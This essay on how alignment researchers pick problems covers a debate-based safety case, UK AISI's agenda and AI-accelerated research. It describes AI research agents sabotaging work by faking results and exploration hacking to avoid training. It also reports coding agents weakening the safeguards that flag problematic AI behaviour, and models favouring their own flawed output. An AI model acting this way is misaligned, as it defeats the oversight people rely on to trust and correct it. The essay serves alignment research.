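Engineers in fields such as defence use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the AI sabotages this research, for example by faking results. The company trains the AI through debate and keeps training it during use. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

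The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε during use.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions between resets, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage requires at least 20 bad actions. The system would make about one error, which isn't enough even if it chose the worst error available. If it took 100,000 actions, it would make about 100 errors and the argument would fail. The argument could also fail if the system coordinated its errors across resets.

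Supporting the second claim takes a further reduction, because nobody can check all the system's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge about each. They then have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. They point out that the procedure could fail if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, since a judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice.

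Buhl and colleagues' notation includes much of the written check. Anyone who replaces a claim with an easier one has to add a "side-claim" explaining why it captures the important parts of the original. The diagram also has places for evidence and for "defeaters", facts that would undermine it. Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes blank. One is for their guess that the main obstacle to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. The other is for the stability assumption that prover-estimator debate needs. They also don't know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they call a major gap.

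Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument also covers only low-stakes uses. If a few errors could be disastrous, the fourth claim is false by definition and the third loses its support, because retraining would come too late. Citing the sketch as evidence that debate makes superhuman AI safe would substitute an easier problem for the original one, though Buhl and colleagues have made the substitution very easy to spot.

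Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, whereas Burns and colleagues define it as reporting one's beliefs. A system could sincerely report a false belief, or hide what it believes and happen to answer correctly. A theorem about correct answers would therefore need another bridging assumption before it applied to a system that hides its motives.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because researchers have mostly presented them as a justification for deploying a system they have already developed. Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less to this sketch, which is meant to guide research on a system that doesn't exist. But it is a good reason to fill in the written check before starting a project, while the answers can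 still change the project.

### Turning gaps into questions for other fields

Buhl and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose alignment team plans to use such sketches to decide what research the field needs. UK AISI observes that when researchers can't see how their projects depend on one another, they tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect more important ones. This is close to Wentworth's complaint about streetlighting, but the remedy is different. The team breaks an alignment proposal into claims, finds the ones without support, and tries to restate them as well-defined problems for specialists who have never worked on alignment. It then funds their work through the Alignment Project, which UK AISI set up to offer up to £1 million.

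The stability assumption shows how the restatement works. Computer scientists know how to make some unreliable computations reliable, for example with error-correcting codes. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks whether similar theorems could hold for arguments in ordinary language. It also asks for a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate could return a system's best guess when nobody can be certain of the answer. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether developers could apply something like continued training to actions a system is only considering, which might extend low-stakes methods to cases where even one mistake is unacceptable.

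Each topic comes with a paragraph on why it matters, which serves as a short bridging argument. A complexity theorist can work on the question without settling every dispute about alignment, so Kwa's complaint about worries that nobody can work on doesn't apply. But some of the questions are far from the original problem. One is whether a factor can be removed from a bound on the circuit size the estimator needs in prover-estimator debate. An answer would be a real theorem but would do little for safety if important arguments turned out to be unstable. The specialists may also follow their own field's interests once they have the problem, just as Turner kept proving theorems about optimal agents.

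The choice of questions also reflects the tools its organisers know. UK AISI acknowledges that many of the questions concern debate and related methods of supervision, and wants to cover other areas in the same detail. If debate is the wrong approach, the answers most specific to it will lose most of their value. One commenter on the agenda doesn't expect debate to work, but was still glad that it led to subproblems that would be useful for other approaches.

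### How much to ask of an early idea

The same commenter raised the strongest objection to writing P down first. Researchers can often formalise a vague notion if it is much smaller than the whole alignment problem, but some notions expand to include the whole problem. The commenter's example was systematic human error, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of people. For such notions, the commenter thought researchers need to study how to build up a concept safely or get it from another learning process. A member of the AISI team replied with a narrower version, in which people are wrong about a small, unknown fraction of questions and the debate should report uncertainty if those errors could change the answer. This version is easier to study but still assumes that the fraction is small.

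Turner likewise warns that relaxation doesn't work on badly posed problems such as free will. But the written check doesn't require a formal definition of P. Carlsmith's definition relies on loose terms such as "main benefits", and he has to discuss edge cases separately, yet it is clear enough to show what is wrong with the lie detector. A researcher who can't state P even loosely can start with a few concrete examples of the feared behaviour. If she can't give those either, she should describe her work as an attempt to find the problem.

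Another objection is that listing assumptions lets researchers hide the difficulty in them. Five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 59% chance of all being true, and readers may not work this out. A single assumption can also contain the whole problem. To check for this, the researcher can ask whether the assumption would solve P without Q. For instance, if misbehaving systems always announced their lies, developers could read the announcements and would hardly need a detector. A commenter on *Problem relaxation as a tactic* described a key skill as switching between asking whether an assumption would make the problem solvable and asking whether researchers are entitled to make it.

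Buhl and colleagues replace the problem of defining scheming, which they consider hard to formalise, with the problem of ruling out exploration hacking. Their argument needs a guarantee that the model isn't avoiding well-rewarded strategies. They think this problem is better defined, and they may be right, but nobody has solved it. Other people can work on the new problem, but the replacement is useful only if it is easier to solve than the original.

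The last objection is that demanding an argument too early would stop people from exploring good ideas. Early work on GPT-2 and Lu's study of a chatbot's "Assistant" character might both have failed to meet such a demand. A funder who rejected every form with a blank entry would reject most exploratory research, including some of the best.

A researcher who leaves an entry blank should therefore limit her claims, but she can keep exploring. Burns and colleagues published their results with the main disanalogies unresolved, and readers could see that the experiment was only a proxy. But blanks can last for years if nobody goes back to them, as happened in the work on sparse autoencoders. The person who fills in the form usually wants the project to continue, so it would help if a colleague who doubts it wrote the entry on what would break the link.

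## How short deadlines and AI researchers change the choice

The problem a researcher writes on such a form could take decades to solve, and she may not have that long. Nanda's team plans for about ten years. Some people expect dangerous AI much sooner and conclude that they should work on whatever gives results first, but an early date alone isn't enough to support that conclusion.

### What a deadline changes

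Suppose that dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived, and that the average wait is *m* years. A project that takes *t* years then has probability e^(−*t*/*m*) of finishing before dangerous AI arrives. Multiplying this probability by the project's relevance gives a rough estimate of the project's value. The table compares two invented projects that would make equal progress if they finished.

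| Average wait for dangerous AI | Quick project (1 year, relevance 0.1) | Slow project (10 years, relevance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.095 | 0.61 |
| 5 years | 0.082 | 0.14 |
| 2 years | 0.061 | 0.007 |

The deadline can reverse the choice. The slow project is about six times as valuable as the quick one if the average wait is twenty years, and still somewhat more valuable if the wait is five. The two are equal at roughly four years, and at two years the quick project is nine times as valuable. The quick project also loses value as the wait shortens, and it becomes the better choice only because the slow project loses value faster.

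If the quick project's relevance is 0.01, the break-even point moves from four years to two. If its relevance is zero, it is worthless however soon it finishes. Gao and Wentworth could therefore agree on when dangerous AI will arrive and still disagree about what to do until then.

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth says the second most common way people avoid the hard parts of alignment is to argue that there is no time to solve them, and that researchers should therefore "pretend that we're going to solve alignment while ignoring them". He admits that this isn't the most charitable summary. A more charitable one is that someone who can't finish the hard part in time should reduce the danger in other ways, such as by catching the cruder kinds of misbehaviour. That is reasonable if she doesn't call it a solution. Researchers can reasonably give up on the slow project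 for lack of time, but they still need other evidence that the quick one is relevant.

The calculation also assumes that the slow project will take ten years whatever happens. AI systems that do research could shorten the project, but they could also make the danger arrive sooner.

### What AI systems can do in research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, finish the work researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

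OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the agents may not have improved that much. Alignment research could go the way it does in Wentworth's story about Bob, because researchers who learn which tasks agents do well have a reason to choose projects made up of those tasks.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Ease of scoring doesn't seem to explain this gap, since developers can fairly easily check whether code runs and how fast. An automatic score lets an agent keep trying, but doesn't guarantee success.

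*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same thing on a harder task. Owen and Bye say AI can already improve a defined measure through open-ended trial and error. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a new paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The evaluators could measure the gains, so the agents didn't fail for lack of a score. However, these are early results from a single technique.

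Other Epoch researchers tested models on the group's own work, such as planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on Epoch's tasks. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmarks.

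On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These weaknesses would be serious in alignment research. For example, someone had to notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate of 0% was the most suspicious number in its results, and an assistant that misses key findings might have reported it as a success.

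A finished paper can hide problems like these. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by nine AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), 114 had integrity defects, and none of the 135 met all the criteria scientists had set. Six of the nine agents produced no papers that passed the integrity review. The study also found that reviewers can learn only so much from the final manuscript, so they may need to check how the agent reached its results.

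### A faster approach to the deadline

AI developers are nevertheless giving agents much more to do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

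METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying how AI assistance affected Anthropic's progress. It estimated that the company was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily judge between these figures because Anthropic removed most of the main evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

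If the higher figure carried over to dangerous abilities, five years of progress at the old rate would take about 2.6 years. In the table, that is short enough to make the quick project better than the slow one. Nobody knows whether it does. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica says it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work.

That uncertainty itself counts against problem-led research. If AI speeds up measurable work most, it may speed up the development of powerful systems more than the conceptual work of aligning them. Theorists working no faster than before would then have less time to finish.

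More agent activity doesn't necessarily mean more scientific progress either. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that its research output rises in proportion to the hours its agents run. It also reports that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### What people should do with their time

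Suppose agents can do and score four years' worth of the work in a ten-year project on their own, ten times as fast as people. The project then takes 6.4 years. Even infinitely fast agents would save only another 0.4 years, because people would still have six years of other work to do.

One conclusion is that people should concentrate on those six years. They should state problems, judge which results matter, and check that an easier problem preserves the original one. This has some support from the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's report, who, according to The Rundown AI, criticised agents' research judgement and attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

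This division of labour may not last. The same interviewees said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. People may also get worse at stating problems if they stop doing experiments. Researchers found the problem of obfuscated arguments, for example, while running trials with human debaters.

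The other conclusion is that people should turn as much of the remaining work as they can into tasks that agents can score. If they could do this for three of the six years, the project would take 3.7 years instead of 6.4. Weak-to-strong generalization already has such a score, the performance gap recovered. Agents could try thousands of training methods and keep those that raise it. On this view, a researcher could contribute more by spending a year designing one good task than by studying the problem herself.

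Everything depends on whether the task is good. Suppose a method's score is its real usefulness plus an unrelated error, both follow bell curves, and the error has three times the spread. Then on average only

1 / (1 + 3²) = 1/10

of any lead in score is real. If agents test a thousand methods instead of ten, the best score will rise a lot, but only a tenth of that rise will be real improvement. The search is still useful, though people will greatly overestimate what they have gained. This is also an optimistic case, because it assumes that agents don't find ways to raise the error deliberately.

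Agents given a badly chosen task would speed up problem substitution. They could perfect the lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, run it on dozens of models and write up every result, while it still missed most lies. A second test that the agents can't see would help, as separate audits did when Anthropic trained Claude on dilemmas like those in its tests. But someone still has to choose one that resembles the original problem more closely than the first test does.

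The two conclusions therefore recommend much the same work at the start. A person who designs a scorable task has to state the original problem and the assumptions that connect the task to it. The conclusions differ about how strong the argument for that connection must be before the agents start. A rough argument may be enough when a run is cheap and people can throw away the results. Relying on one is much riskier when a company will train its next model with whichever method scores best.

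### Leaving the hard parts to AI

People could also ask AI systems to do the conceptual work. Wentworth considers this the most common way of avoiding that work. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he describes researchers who propose to outsource the hard parts to a future AI and to "just" align that AI without understanding those parts themselves. By hard parts he mostly means understanding agency in general and what goes on inside neural networks.

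He expects this plan to fail as other workarounds do, leaving the hard parts no better understood. The plan also looks circular. If people can't check an AI's solution to alignment, they have to trust what the AI tells them about it, and getting an AI to report honestly on things people can't check is a large part of the original problem. Soares criticised the proposal to train truthful systems for a similar reason.

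Wentworth has the same complaint about plans to recruit people into the field in the hope that they will solve the hard parts. A commenter extended the complaint to academic machine learning, where researchers leave the job of writing down human values to engineers or even users. Delegating a problem to a person or a machine doesn't solve it if everyone who receives it passes it on.

Wentworth wrote this in 2022, when outsourcing research to AI was mostly a plan. The usual reply today is that near-term systems will do much of the work whether or not anyone approves, so researchers should learn to use them well. Anthropic's figure of 26% makes that prediction hard to dispute. But the circularity objection still applies, because Claude could lead all of a company's research without solving the hard parts.

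A better reply is that the first AI researchers don't have to be superintelligent. People might be able to control a system of roughly human ability without fully solving alignment, and might recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for such a system but left gaps in it. Whether this reply succeeds depends mainly on how well people can check the system's output.

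AI researchers can check mathematics fairly well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A proof has definite steps, so everyone can agree that a wrong sign is an error. But a mistaken account of what it means for a network to have a goal could go unnoticed for years, and a model that prefers its own work to better human work would be a poor judge of such an account.

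Developers also have to make sure agents don't damage the safeguards around them. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A company that relied on agents for its safety research would need a way to detect this that the agents couldn't change.

One commenter on Wentworth's post defended looking for what they called "cheats", solutions that work regardless of how the details of the hard parts turn out. Machine learning is a cheat in this sense, because developers can train a network to do a task they don't understand. The commenter thought any realistic solution to alignment would have to be some kind of cheat, and AI researchers would be a natural candidate. But they agreed with Wentworth that nobody can find an adequate cheat without a good idea of where the hard parts are.

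People may be able to delegate some conceptual work before they know how to check a whole solution. The researcher who spent a year trying to define deception could ask agents to look for counterexamples to each of his definitions. They might come up with the system that keeps its overseers too confused to believe anything in particular, and he could see at once that his definition had missed it. He would still have to decide how to repair the definition, and if the agents stopped finding counterexamples, he wouldn't know whether any remained.
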